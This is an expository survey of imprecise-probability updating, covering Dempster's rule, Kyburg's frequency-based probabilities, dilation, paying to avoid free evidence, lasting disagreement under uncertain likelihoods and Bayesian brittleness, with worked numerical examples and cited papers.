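A well-known puzzle shows the drawback of Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. One of three prisoners has been chosen at random for parole, and the other two will be executed. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard names B. If A is to be paroled, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how he would choose. A's probability of parole was 1/3 before the guard answered. It becomes exactly 1/2 under Dempster's rule and exactly 0 under the geometric rule. Each rule would have given the same answer if the guard had named C.

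This makes an agent who follows Dempster's rule easy to exploit. Before the guard speaks, she would pay 0.66 for a ticket worth 1 if A is executed. Afterwards, whatever he says, she would pay 0.49 for a ticket worth 1 if A is paroled. She would then have spent 1.15 on two tickets that together are certain to pay only 1. Pointwise conditioning gives a range of 0 to 1/2 and never leads to a sure loss of this kind. Gong and Meng observe that avoiding sure loss and learning from complete ignorance both seem like basic requirements, but none of the three rules meets both.

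Dempster's rule can also sharpen a credence by relying on an assumption the agent did not mean to make. Suppose a boxer is about to fight a wrestler, and the agent's range for the boxer winning is 0 to 1. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness who saw both results reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Dempster's rule then gives the boxer a probability of exactly 1/2. Gong and Meng point out that this makes sense if the coin somehow decided the fight, but not if the witness merely noticed a coincidence, which is the natural reading.

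Changing the updating rule does not always restore learning. *Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* (2011) studies a family of models in which ambiguity grows with learning under pointwise conditioning and under two alternatives, the optimistic and pessimistic rules.

### Probabilities from known frequencies

The philosopher Henry Kyburg developed a system that uses no priors. It bases the probability of a claim about a particular case on what the agent knows about frequencies among similar cases. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* defends this system as a way for evidentialists to avoid inertia.

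The agent usually knows several relevant frequencies, so Kyburg gives rules for choosing among them. If two frequencies conflict, she should prefer the one for the narrower class. For example, most swans are white but most Australian swans aren't, so she should conclude that an Australian swan probably isn't white. She should also prefer a frequency based on more of what she knows about how the case arose, such as how someone chose the pile a card came from. These two rules apply only when neither frequency's range lies inside the other's. Otherwise, under a third rule, Precision, she should use the narrower range. If 5% to 99% of today's tosses of a pound coin landed heads, but 49% to 51% of pound coin tosses in general do, she should use the second range.

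Precision prevents inertia. An agent with no relevant evidence has a range of 0 to 1, and any narrower range she comes to accept lies inside it and so replaces it. Suppose she is about to draw from a tarot deck and knows nothing about its contents, so her probability of drawing a Fool ranges from 0 to 1. A reliable witness then tells her that 90% of the cards are Fools. Her probability becomes exactly 0.9, even though she does not know whether the draw will be random. To reach 0.9 by pointwise conditioning, she would need to assume something about how the card is drawn.

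With a coin, she has to infer the frequency from a sample. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a standard 95% confidence interval for the frequency of heads is 0.469 to 0.531. If 95% confidence is enough for her to accept that the frequency lies in that interval, the interval becomes her credence range for heads on the next toss. If she requires 99%, her range is 0.459 to 0.541. The confidence level she requires is another threshold that the evidence about the coin does not determine, though it governs how readily she accepts conclusions rather than which priors she may hold.

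Once she accepts the interval, she ignores the possibility that the frequency lies outside it, until new evidence makes her reconsider. This can be a mistake. It also departs from Bayes' rule, which would never let her rule out a frequency just because the tosses made it unlikely. There may be no conditional probability function that always stays within her ranges. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* therefore grants that Kyburg's probabilities are an unattractive guide to ideally rational decisions, and that accuracy-based arguments for Bayes' rule would undermine his way of updating if they could be successfully extended to imprecise credences.

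It is also laborious, because the agent has to reconsider all her evidence whenever she learns something new. The paper suggests that Kyburg's followers could sometimes use pointwise conditioning as a convenient approximation. But they would first have to use Kyburg's own rules to get a narrower range, because pointwise conditioning on a vacuous prior would bring the inertia back.

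## Dilation: when every possible observation widens the range

Evidence neither narrows nor widens a vacuous prior. With other credal sets, every possible result of an observation can widen the range for an event, even if the agent's credence in that event was precise beforehand.

Suppose an agent wonders whether a foreign parliament passed a certain law yesterday. Her credal set has two members, one of which gives this a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. Someone is also about to toss a fair coin, and both members treat the toss as independent of the vote. Say that the coin and the vote "match" if the coin lands heads and the law passed, or if the coin lands tails and the law failed. A member that gives the law a probability of p gives a match a probability of

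0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5.

The agent's credence in a match is therefore exactly 0.5. Then she sees the coin land heads. There is now a match only if the law passed, so her range for a match is 0.1 to 0.9. If she had seen tails, there would be a match only if the law failed, and her range would again be 0.1 to 0.9.

This is the standard example of dilation. An observation dilates an event A if, for every possible result E,

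lower P(A | E) < lower P(A) ≤ upper P(A) < upper P(A | E).

A single probability function can't behave this way, because its probability for an event is always an average of the probabilities it would give after each possible result. This is true of each member of the agent's set. The member at 0.1 moves from 0.5 to 0.1 after heads and to 0.9 after tails, and the other member does the reverse. Either result separates them, but which member is lower depends on the result.

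### The conditions for dilation

In 1993, Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman worked out when dilation can occur. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld 1994) explains that the set must leave open whether an observation raises or lowers the event's probability. After each result, the lowest probability for the event must come from members in which that result lowered the event's probability, and the highest from members in which it raised it. If the event and the observation are independent in every member, there is no dilation.

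In an example from Peter Walley, someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss has a probability of exactly 0.5 of landing heads, but the second may depend on the first in some unknown way. At one extreme, the second toss is certain to match the first, and at the other it is certain to differ. An agent who sees only the second toss therefore goes from a probability of 0.5 that the first landed heads to a range of 0 to 1, whichever way the second landed.

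Dilation is hard to avoid. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that if an agent has an imprecise credence in any event, and there are coins she knows are independent of it, some event will dilate. Suppose her range for rain is 0.2 to 0.4. Matching rain with a fair coin does not produce dilation, since her credence in a match would go from 0.5 to either 0.2–0.4 or 0.6–0.8, neither of which includes 0.5. But she can add a biased coin with a 0.3 chance of heads. Her range for "rain or heads on the biased coin" is 0.44 to 0.58, which includes 0.5. If she matches this event with the fair coin, her credence in a match is exactly 0.5 before the fair coin lands. Afterwards it is 0.44 to 0.58 if the coin lands heads and 0.42 to 0.56 if it lands tails.

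Ordinary statistical evidence is less likely to cause dilation, because the likelihoods limit how much the members' updates can differ. Suppose an agent divides a coin's possible chances of heads into ten equal bands, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. Every member gives each band a probability of exactly 0.1 but may distribute it in any way within the band. One toss dilates the agent's credences only for the two middle bands. For the band from 0.5 to 0.6, the credence becomes 0.093 to 0.130 after heads and 0.074 to 0.109 after tails. For the highest band, heads gives a range of 0.167 to 0.217, which is wider than before but lies entirely above 0.1. With a hundred bands, one toss would still cause dilation only for the middle two.

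### Contamination sets

Statisticians often use contamination sets to check how much a conclusion depends on their model. Such a set contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to the model, a fixed probability function P, and weight ε to any other probability function. Here ε is the probability the statistician allows for the model being wrong in some unspecified way.

If an event A is neither certain nor impossible, its range runs from (1 − ε)P(A) to (1 − ε)P(A) + ε, so its width is ε. Suppose the agent then learns B, which leaves A open. The lower end is lowest if the contaminating function is certain that B happens without A, and the upper end is highest if it is certain that they happen together. The new range runs from

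If a credal set contains every mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is a fixed probability function and Q can be any probability function, then after learning B the probability of A ranges from (1 − ε)P(A and B) / ((1 − ε)P(B) + ε) to ((1 − ε)P(A and B) + ε) / ((1 − ε)P(B) + ε).

If ε is 0.1, and A and B are independent under P with probability 0.5 each, the range for A starts as 0.45 to 0.55. Learning that B happened widens it to 0.225/0.55 to 0.325/0.55, or about 0.41 to 0.59. Learning that B did not happen widens it to the same range.

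Seidenfeld and Wasserman's condition says how close to independent the events must be. Let d be P(A and B) − P(A)P(B), which is positive if P treats B as evidence for A. If d is positive, learning whether B happened dilates A exactly when ε is greater than both

d / (P(A)P(not B)) and d / (P(not A)P(B)).

If d is negative, ε must be greater than both −d/(P(A)P(B)) and −d/(P(not A)P(not B)). If d is zero, any positive ε is enough. When both events have probability 0.5, ε must be more than four times the absolute value of d. So if ε is 0.1, learning whether B happened dilates A unless it would change P's probability for A by at least 0.05.

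Stronger evidence avoids dilation in the strict sense, but it still widens the range. If P(A | B) is 0.8 instead of 0.5, learning B moves the range for A from 0.45–0.55 to about 0.65–0.84. Subtracting the lower end of the general formula from the upper end gives the new width,

ε / ((1 − ε)P(B) + ε),

which is greater than ε whenever P(B) is less than 1. No experiment can therefore narrow the range for an event in this model without settling the event outright. The less probable the result was, the wider the range becomes.

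Long records are therefore especially damaging. Suppose an agent with an ε of 0.1 watches a series of fair coin tosses that are irrelevant to A under P.

| Tosses seen | Range for A | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.11 to 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.004 to 0.996 | 0.99 |

Any particular series of ten tosses has a probability of about one in a thousand under P. But some contaminating functions give that series probability 1 and A probability 0, and others give both probability 1. Each makes the series about a thousand times more probable than P does, so updating on the series shifts most of the weight in each mixture from P to the contaminating function.

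Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that whether a credal set dilates depends on its shape rather than its size. Among sets centred on a uniform distribution, they find that only one shape never dilates, the density ratio set, which contains every distribution that is at most k times as dense at any point as at any other. If k is 11/9, an event with probability 0.5 under the uniform distribution has the same initial range as before, 0.45 to 0.55. Because the limit on the ratio also holds within any part of the space, the range stays the same after any observation that is irrelevant to the event under the uniform distribution. This is consistent with the result about coins, because no event has a probability of exactly 0.5 under every member of a density ratio set. Adding a coin that is fair under every member produces a set with a different shape.

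### Dilation in the long run

In the coin-toss table, the contaminating function can change how probable the data are. Statisticians more often contaminate only the prior over a hidden quantity and keep the likelihoods fixed. This is a much milder form of imprecision, but Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed in 1997 that it can still cause dilation that worsens as the data accumulate.

Suppose an agent makes n independent measurements of some quantity, each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The usual 95% interval is the average measurement plus or minus 1.96/√n. Before she sees the data, every member of her credal set gives this interval a probability of exactly 0.95 of containing the true value, because it has that chance whatever the true value is. If she had a precise and fairly smooth prior, she would still give it a probability of about 0.95 after many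 measurements, so it would also be roughly her 95% credible interval.

Now suppose she contaminates a standard normal prior with an ε of 0.1, and her measurements average 0. One member of the set puts the whole contaminating 10% on a single value just outside the usual interval. The data fit that value about 0.15 times as well as they fit 0, whatever n is. The normal part of the prior spreads its probability over many values, and the share close enough to 0 to fit the data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. As n grows, the single value therefore ends up with almost all of this member's probability, and the lower probability of the usual interval tends to zero.

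Intervals whose width shrinks like √(log n / n) avoid this. The table compares the usual interval with one that extends √(2 ln n / n) on either side of the average.

| Measurements | Usual interval | Lower probability | Wider interval | Lower probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.196 | 0.82 | ±0.303 | 0.987 |
| 10,000 | ±0.0196 | 0.36 | ±0.0429 | 0.9989 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.00196 | 0.055 | ±0.00526 | 0.9999 |

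As n grows, values just outside the wider interval fit the data worse and worse, and this more than offsets the thinning of the smooth part of the prior.

Merging theorems don't apply to this set. It has infinitely many extreme points, because the contaminating 10% can be concentrated on any possible value. These extreme points also assign probability zero to different events. For example, only the one that concentrates the 10% on 0.02 gives a positive probability to the true value being exactly 0.02.

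Each member may still come to give the usual interval a probability near 0.95. After 10,000 measurements averaging 0, the member that concentrates on 0.02 gives that interval a probability of only 0.38. If the average is still 0 after a million measurements, the data have almost ruled out 0.02, and this member gives the new, shorter interval a probability of 0.95. But other members concentrate on values just outside the new interval, so the lower probability keeps falling.

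How bad this is depends on what the agent wants to know. The usual interval shrinks as she adds data, so the claim that it contains the true value becomes more exact. But her range for a fixed claim, such as that the true value is within 0.1 of zero, narrows. After 100 measurements averaging 0, the claim's lower probability is 0.41, and after 10,000 it is practically 1. An agent who needs to know the value to within 0.1 can become effectively sharp despite the dilation. Even after a million measurements, the interval she needs is only 2.7 times as long as the usual one.

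### Dilation and distention

Seidenfeld and his co-authors presented dilation as the opposite of merging. Stewart and Nielsen object that dilation is about the width for one event, while the theorems on merging are about the largest difference over all events. They use the term "distention" for when an observation increases this largest difference, the credal set's diameter, whatever the result. An observation can dilate an event without distending the set, as in the matching example, or distend the set without dilating any event.

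It can also do both, as in a third example from Stewart and Nielsen. One member assigns four states probabilities of 0.01, 0.37, 0.30 and 0.32, and the other assigns them 0.20, 0.41, 0.01 and 0.38. The agent learns whether the actual state is one of the first two. The event in question is that the actual state is the first or third.

| Example | Event's range before | Event's range after each result | Diameter before | Diameter after each result |
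|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilation only | 0.5 | 0.1–0.9 or 0.1–0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 or 0.8 |
| Distention only | No event dilates | No event dilates | 0.1 | 0.167 or 0.107 |
| Both | 0.21–0.31 | 0.03–0.33 or 0.03–0.48 | 0.29 | 0.30 or 0.46 |

The contaminated prior also shows both. Its diameter starts at 0.1 and is at least 0.99 after a million measurements averaging 0, because the member that concentrates on exactly 0 then gives that value a probability of 0.99, while others give it a probability of zero.

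Stewart and Nielsen are right that dilation does not contradict merging. The two members in the matching example agree on what is impossible, so they merge if the agent keeps getting suitable evidence. Suppose that after seeing heads she receives three independent reports that the law passed, each nine times as likely if it passed as if it didn't. Her range for a match narrows from 0.1–0.9 to 0.988–0.9998. If she hadn't seen the coin, the same reports would have left her credence in a match at exactly 0.5, so the observation that dilated her range was also a step towards finding out whether there is a match.

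Distention is a more direct obstacle to consensus. If the probability functions in the set belong to different people who can act only once they nearly agree, someone could choose an experiment that is sure to push them further apart in the short run. But Stewart and Nielsen caution against drawing general lessons from any one measure. In their example of distention without dilation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how far apart two probability functions are, does not increase after every result.

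### Is the evidence irrelevant?

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White used dilation to argue against imprecise credences. In his example, the agent has no idea whether some claim X is true, so her range for it is 0 to 1. White knows whether X is true. He takes a fair coin, painted so that she can't tell which side is heads, and writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" facing up.

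The coin has now landed heads if and only if X is true. The agent's credence in heads was exactly 0.5, but now ranges from 0 to 1. It would have the same range if the coin had landed with "not X" facing up.

White thinks this is absurd, because seeing a claim the agent knows nothing about should not affect her credence that a fair coin landed heads. It also seems to violate Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that an agent's present credence should match the credence she expects to have later. The agent knows that her range for heads will be 0 to 1 whatever she sees, so the principle seems to require that it be 0 to 1 already.

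Joyce replies that the observation is relevant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is irrelevant only for a member that gives X a probability of exactly 0.5. A member that gives X a probability of 0.9 should give heads a probability of 0.9 after seeing "X" facing up, since the true claim is on the heads side. Hart and Titelbaum argue that learning an "if and only if" claim is unintuitive even for agents with precise credences, so our intuitions about such cases may be unreliable.

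In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler trace the puzzle to an ambiguity about independence. For a single probability function, two events are independent exactly when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. For a credal set, the two conditions are not equivalent. Suppose a set has two members, and learning B would raise the first's probability for A from 0.4 to 0.6 and lower the second's from 0.6 to 0.4. The agent's range for A would stay the same, but neither member treats A and B as independent.

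In White's example, the coin toss is independent of whether X is true, but not of which claim lands facing up. If the agent knew that the toss and the observation were independent, every member of her credal set would give X a probability of 0.5, and there would be no dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler conclude that the most striking examples of dilation rest on faulty reasoning or badly constructed credal sets. Their diagnosis of White's example relies on Seidenfeld and Wasserman's results. They also propose their own exact conditions for dilation, but Nielsen and Stewart (2021) find exceptions to some of them in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*.

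This answers the complaint about irrelevance, but not the one about Reflection. To answer that one, Joyce's defenders distinguish a credal set from the ranges it produces. After the agent sees "X", every member of her credal set gives heads the same probability as X, and after she sees "not X", every member gives heads the same probability as "not X". The range for heads is the same in both cases, but the sets of probability functions are different, so there is no single later state that she should already be in.

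Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account still leads to inconsistent beliefs if one accepts Reflection, so its defenders must either find a good reason to reject Reflection or accept precise credences in White's example. Another option is to replace Reflection with a principle meant for sets of credences. Molinari (2023) proposes such principles in *Trust the Evidence* and proves that an agent whose credal set gives every possibility a positive probability will defer to her better-informed future self as one of them requires.

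Another complaint is that dilation leaves the agent less informed than she was. In *Dilation and Informativeness* (2022), Bradley tries several measures of how informative a credal set is and concludes that the complaint fails. In the matching example, the agent has learned how the coin landed and forgotten nothing. Constantinos Goutis similarly argued, in a comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, that dilation reveals uncertainty that was already there. Before the toss, the agent's credence in a match was precise, but her probability for "heads and a match" was already either 0.05 or 0.45.

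A narrow range is therefore not always a sign of good evidence. The agent's credence in a match was exactly 0.5 because the coin was fair, even though she knew almost nothing about the vote.

### Paying not to learn

The harder, practical problem is that dilation can make an agent with imprecise credences willing to pay to avoid free evidence. Joseph Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld call such a payment "negative tuition". By contrast, an agent with precise credences who maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967.

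Suppose the agent can buy a ticket for 4 that pays 10 if the coin and the vote match. She follows Γ-maximin, so she chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. If she decides before seeing the coin, the ticket has an expected gain of exactly 1, so she buys it. If she sees the coin first, the expected gain ranges from −3 to 5, whichever way the coin landed, so she turns the ticket down. She can foresee this, so she would pay up to 1 to avoid seeing the coin.

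Yet if the agent held any single credence function from her set, she would want to look. With a probability of 0.9 for the law, she would buy the ticket after heads, for an expected gain of 5, and decline it after tails. That plan is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 1 for buying the ticket without looking. With a probability of 0.1, she would do the opposite and also expect 2.5. The information is valuable in both cases, but the two plans for using it are opposite, so under her cautious rule she gives up the bet.

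She could resolve in advance to buy the ticket whatever the coin shows, which would guarantee that looking does no harm. But once she had seen the coin, Γ-maximin would require her to abandon the plan. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, therefore treat sequential decision-making as central to the puzzle. They show that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise credences under the plausible decision rules they consider. They prefer rules that only permit an agent to avoid free evidence to rules that require her to avoid it.

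A more permissive rule allows any option that is best according to at least one member of the set. After seeing the coin, the agent could then either buy the ticket or decline it. This rule does not require her to pay to avoid looking, so it is less troubling than one that requires negative tuition. But she still loses the guarantee from Good's theorem that free evidence will not lower her expected utility.

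She could also change how she updates. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, examine this option and a ban on credal sets that dilate. They argue that the alternative update rules are no better, and Gong and Meng found that Dempster's rule and the geometric rule can give opposite results, with one widening a range and the other narrowing it on the same evidence. A ban would be very restrictive, because almost any imprecise credence leads to dilation once there are coins to toss.

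Stewart and Nielsen point out that an agent with precise credences can also want to avoid free evidence if her probabilities are not countably additive. This never happens if she considers only finitely many possibilities, whereas the imprecise agent faces the problem with just one coin and one vote.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld suggest that how to respond to dilation depends on why the credal set is wide. A statistician may use a set only because working out an exact prior would take too long, in which case more work on the prior would reduce the dilation. If the set is instead a complete description of what the agent believes, more work cannot uncover a more exact opinion. They also mention real examples of dilation, including an expert system scenario in which Weichselberger and Pöhlmann noticed it and suggested not gathering the information that caused it. When Wasserman and Seidenfeld wrote,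 no one had measured how often dilation affects events that people care about. They advised statisticians not to worry yet, but not to dismiss it as unimportant.

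## When the meaning of the evidence is itself uncertain

Dilation can occur even when the agent knows exactly how probable each observation is under each hypothesis. Often she does not. Suppose inspectors take samples from sites across a country to find out whether it has a covert nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue in a sample suggests that the country has one, but the agent may be unsure how often samples would contain residue with a programme and how often without one. She then has to learn how strongly residue indicates a programme while using it to judge whether there is one.

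Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz model this situation in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016). The world is in one of two states, A or B, and two learners see the same endless series of signals, each either a or b. Unlike in Epstein and Schneider's refilled urns, the chance of signal a in each state stays the same from one signal to the next, but the learners don't know what it is.

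Each learner has a prior probability π for state A and two densities. The density f<sub>A</sub>(p) describes how plausible the learner finds it that signal a has chance p in state A, and f<sub>B</sub>(p) does the same for state B. Both densities are positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so neither learner rules out any chance in either state.

### What an endless record teaches

Suppose r of the first n signals are a. If the state is A, the learner's probability for this record is

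∫ p<sup>r</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−r</sup> f<sub>A</sub>(p) dp,

and if the state is B, f<sub>B</sub> replaces f<sub>A</sub>. As n grows, the first part of the integrand becomes negligible except where p is very close to the observed frequency. If that frequency settles at ρ, only the values of the densities at ρ matter, and the ratio of the two integrals approaches f<sub>B</sub>(ρ)/f<sub>A</sub>(ρ). Bayes' rule then gives the learner's limiting probability for A as

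1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × f<sub>B</sub>(ρ)/f<sub>A</sub>(ρ)).

This ratio is neither zero nor infinite, so the learner never becomes certain of the state, and the prior still matters however long the record is.

Suppose two learners both start with a probability of 0.5 for A. One finds the observed frequency nine times as plausible in state A as in state B, so the ratio is 1/9 and the limiting probability is 0.9. The other finds it equally plausible in both states, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5. Their probabilities for A therefore differ by 0.4 even after they have seen all the evidence.

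If the learners knew the likelihoods, this would not happen. Suppose they are certain that signal a has a chance of 0.75 in state A and 0.25 in state B. If 600 of the first 1,000 signals are a, they become practically certain of A, because 0.6 is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25. Yet under their model, the probability of seeing so few a signals is less than one in a trillion trillion, even in state A. Acemoglu and colleagues find it unappealing that the learners attribute this mismatch to chance and never question their model.

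An earlier version of the paper, *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (2006), shows that the learners will still come to agree under a weaker assumption, that both are certain that a is the more common signal in state A and b in state B. But this certainty isn't always reasonable. Residue at three sites would look like conclusive evidence, whereas residue in every building in the country would suggest faulty detectors or something unusual in the local geology.

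### A little doubt and a lasting disagreement

One might expect almost certain learners to end up almost in agreement. The following example shows why they may not.

Ruth starts with a probability of 2/3 for state A and Sam with 1/3. Ruth expects the signal to match the state 76% of the time, and Sam expects 74%. Each is 99% sure that the true figure is within half a percentage point of the one they expect, and spreads the other 1% evenly over all values from 0% to 100%. The table shows the probabilities they give to A after an endless record of signals.

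| Long-run frequency of a | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.0002 | 0.33 |
| 26% | 0.67 | 0.00005 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 74% | 0.67 | 0.9998 |
| 76% | 0.99995 | 0.33 |

If the frequency is 76%, Ruth is practically certain that the state is A, but Sam concludes that the signals don't work as he thought. He finds that frequency equally plausible in both states, so he returns to his prior. In advance, Ruth is 99% sure that she will learn the state and 99% sure that Sam won't. Sam is equally sure that he will learn it and that Ruth won't.

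Shrinking the doubts does not remove the disagreement, provided that the two expected figures also move closer together and the narrow ranges around them never overlap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this can happen near every model with known likelihoods, for any finite number of states and signals. As the doubts vanish, each learner becomes certain of learning the truth, but also certain that the disagreement between them will remain above some fixed level.

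The example depends on both the doubts and the difference in expectations. Without the doubts, Ruth and Sam would both become certain of A, since 76% is much closer to 74% than to 26%. If they had the doubts but both expected 76%, their credences would end up less than 0.0002 apart after observing that frequency.

Their disagreement also takes a long time to appear. The next table shows what happens if 76% of the signals at every stage are *a*.

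| Signals seen | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.9998 | 0.998 |
| 5,000 | 0.9999 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 0.9999 | 0.33 |

At first, Sam can easily explain 76% as a chance deviation from 74%, so he learns almost as quickly as Ruth. After several thousand signals that explanation becomes implausible, and he begins to doubt the signals instead. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this period of near agreement can last for any number of signals if the doubts are small enough. An agent who sees only a moderate amount of data could therefore treat the likelihoods as known with little error.

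### Thin tails and thick tails

The theorem shows only that some nearby models produce lasting disagreement. Ruth's and Sam's densities are unusual because they drop abruptly at the edges of a narrow range. If the densities are smoother, whether disagreement lasts depends on how quickly the densities fall with distance from the expected frequency.

Suppose Ruth now expects the signal to match the state 80% of the time, Sam expects 60%, and both start at 0.5. If the frequency of a settles at 80%, it is 20 percentage points from the frequency Sam expected in state A and 40 from the frequency he expected in state B. How strongly does this favour A?

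If his densities are bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, he finds the frequency about 400 times as plausible in state A, so his probability for A approaches 0.998. With a standard deviation of 5 points, it approaches a value within a ten-billionth of 1. The tails of a bell curve fall so fast that narrowing the curve makes the nearer explanation even more plausible relative to the other. The same is true of distributions with exponential tails, so a small amount of doubt doesn't prevent agreement for them either.

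But if the tails follow a power of the distance, such as its inverse square, doubling the distance divides the density by four, however narrow the distribution is. Sam's probability for A then approaches 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, while Ruth's is nearly 1. Shrinking their doubts further would not remove this gap.

Such thick tails are plausible. If a learner would use a bell curve but doesn't know how wide to make it, averaging over the possible widths can produce a t-distribution, which has polynomial tails. With smooth densities like these, though, a small difference in the learners' expectations leads to only a small lasting disagreement. If Sam had expected 79% instead of 60%, his probability for A would have approached 0.9997.

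### Agreement about the signals but not the state

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still applies here. Ruth and Sam give positive probability to the same events, so their opinions about future signals merge. After a long record in which 76% of the signals are a, both give a probability of about 0.76 to the next signal being a. But they disagree about whether those signals come from state A or state B, and no future signal will settle that.

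People often want to learn what the signals are evidence of, rather than to forecast them. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of economists assessing a policy, who want to know what it will do, not what the next published estimate of its effect will be.

They also describe a market in which this difference changes behaviour. Sam owns an asset that will pay 1 if the state is A and nothing otherwise. Ruth can offer to buy it either before or after they both see the signals, at a price Sam can only accept or refuse. Sam's probability for A is 1/3 and Ruth's is 2/3, so before the signals he will accept 1/3. If they knew the likelihoods, they would agree after the signals and have nothing to gain by trading then. Ruth would therefore buy at once, for an expected gain of 1/3. With their slight doubts about the signals, she prefers to wait. She thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the state is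 A, in which case she will know the asset is worth 1 while Sam will still sell it for 1/3, giving her a gain of 2/3. Her expected gain from waiting is therefore about 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

### From two learners to one credal set

A single agent could have both Ruth's and Sam's probability functions in her credal set. After a long record with 76% a's, her credence in A would range at least from 0.33 to 0.99995, yet her forecast for the next signal could be almost precise.

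The result carries over only if the members of her set disagree about how often the signals occur, as well as about the state. Suppose instead that they all have Ruth's densities, and their priors for A range from 1/3 to 2/3. A frequency of 76% then narrows that range to between 0.9998 and 0.99995, although a frequency of 60% would leave it unchanged. The members that end up uncertain must also assign some probability to frequencies far from those they expect. An agent who is unsure how reliable her evidence is has good reason to include such members.

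The agent must also keep the members that predicted badly, as pointwise conditioning does. Sam's function gives a frequency of 76% about 1/6,600 of the density that Ruth's does, so an agent who used a likelihood cutoff of 0.001 would eventually discard Sam's function and be left with Ruth's near-certainty, even though Ruth's and Sam's expectations differed by only two percentage points.

*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg 2025) gives a general condition for lasting polarization between agents who agree on the likelihoods. At least one other state must give every signal the same probability as the true state does. Ruth and Sam meet this condition if we include the frequency in the state, since "A with 76% a's" and "B with 76% a's" give each signal the same probability.

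Danenberg also shows that agents can polarize on every question at once. In one example, two voters learn that the best economic and immigration policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. On both issues, the first voter's probability that the liberal policy is best rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. If the two voters' probability functions make up one credal set, its range of probabilities on each issue doubles in width, and more evidence of the same kind won't narrow it.

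Learners can also be wrong about how evidence reaches them. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), each agent sees some of her predecessors' choices before making her own. An arbitrarily small error about which choices are shown can prevent the agents from ever reliably learning the truth. For example, when an agent isn't shown a predecessor's choice, she may take this as proof that the predecessor chose one option when he actually chose the other. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026) likewise finds that Bayesian learning can fail because agents can't use the data they receive to distinguish between possible states of the world.

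### Infinitely many possible observations

With two kinds of signal, Ruth and Sam at least agree about future signals. If an observation can take infinitely many values, they can disagree even about future observations.

*Bayesian Brittleness* (Sullivan 2015) summarizes an example that the statistician David Freedman gave in the 1960s. Suppose each observation is the number of failures before the first success in a series of attempts, and each attempt has a 1/4 chance of success. The agent's prior covers all distributions over the whole numbers, not only those of this form, and gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true one. Yet as the data accumulate, she becomes certain that the chance of success is 3/4. She then expects three quarters of the observations to be zero, although only about a quarter of those she has seen are.

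This is possible because a distribution can closely match the true one on the common values and still be badly wrong about the rare large ones. Those rare values can count so heavily against the distributions near the truth that the agent comes to favour a distant one. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and Freedman found more natural examples, in which the agent estimates the centre of a distribution whose shape she doesn't know.

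Suppose a credal set contains Freedman's prior and another prior that gives the true distribution a positive probability. The agent's range for seeing no failures next time converges to 0.25 to 0.75. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply, because Freedman's prior gives the true distribution a probability of 0.

Sullivan reports that Diaconis and Freedman found that such priors have small measure but are topologically typical. Belot used the same topological standard against Bayesianism, and anyone who rejects that standard can regard these priors as rare. Wasserman (2013), in *Wasserman on Wasserman*, nevertheless thinks that nobody has adequately answered Freedman's 1965 theorem on the subject.

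One way to exclude these priors is to use a stricter notion of neighbourhood. Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that an agent converges to the true distribution if she gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is very large for distributions that make actual observations far too improbable. But an agent can't check that her prior meets the condition without knowing something about the true distribution.

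### Brittle conclusions

In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) ask how much small errors in a model can matter. For coin tosses, such errors usually matter little. Suppose a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, and a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row. The probability that it is the trick coin is about 0.91, and miscounting the coins by two barely changes this.

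For continuous quantities the answer is very different. The paper starts with an ordinary model and prior, then allows each distribution in the model to change by up to a total variation distance of α. This produces a set of priors, so the agent has a range for whatever she wants to estimate. If she measures finely enough, her range after seeing the data includes every value possible under the original model, however small α is and however much data she has.

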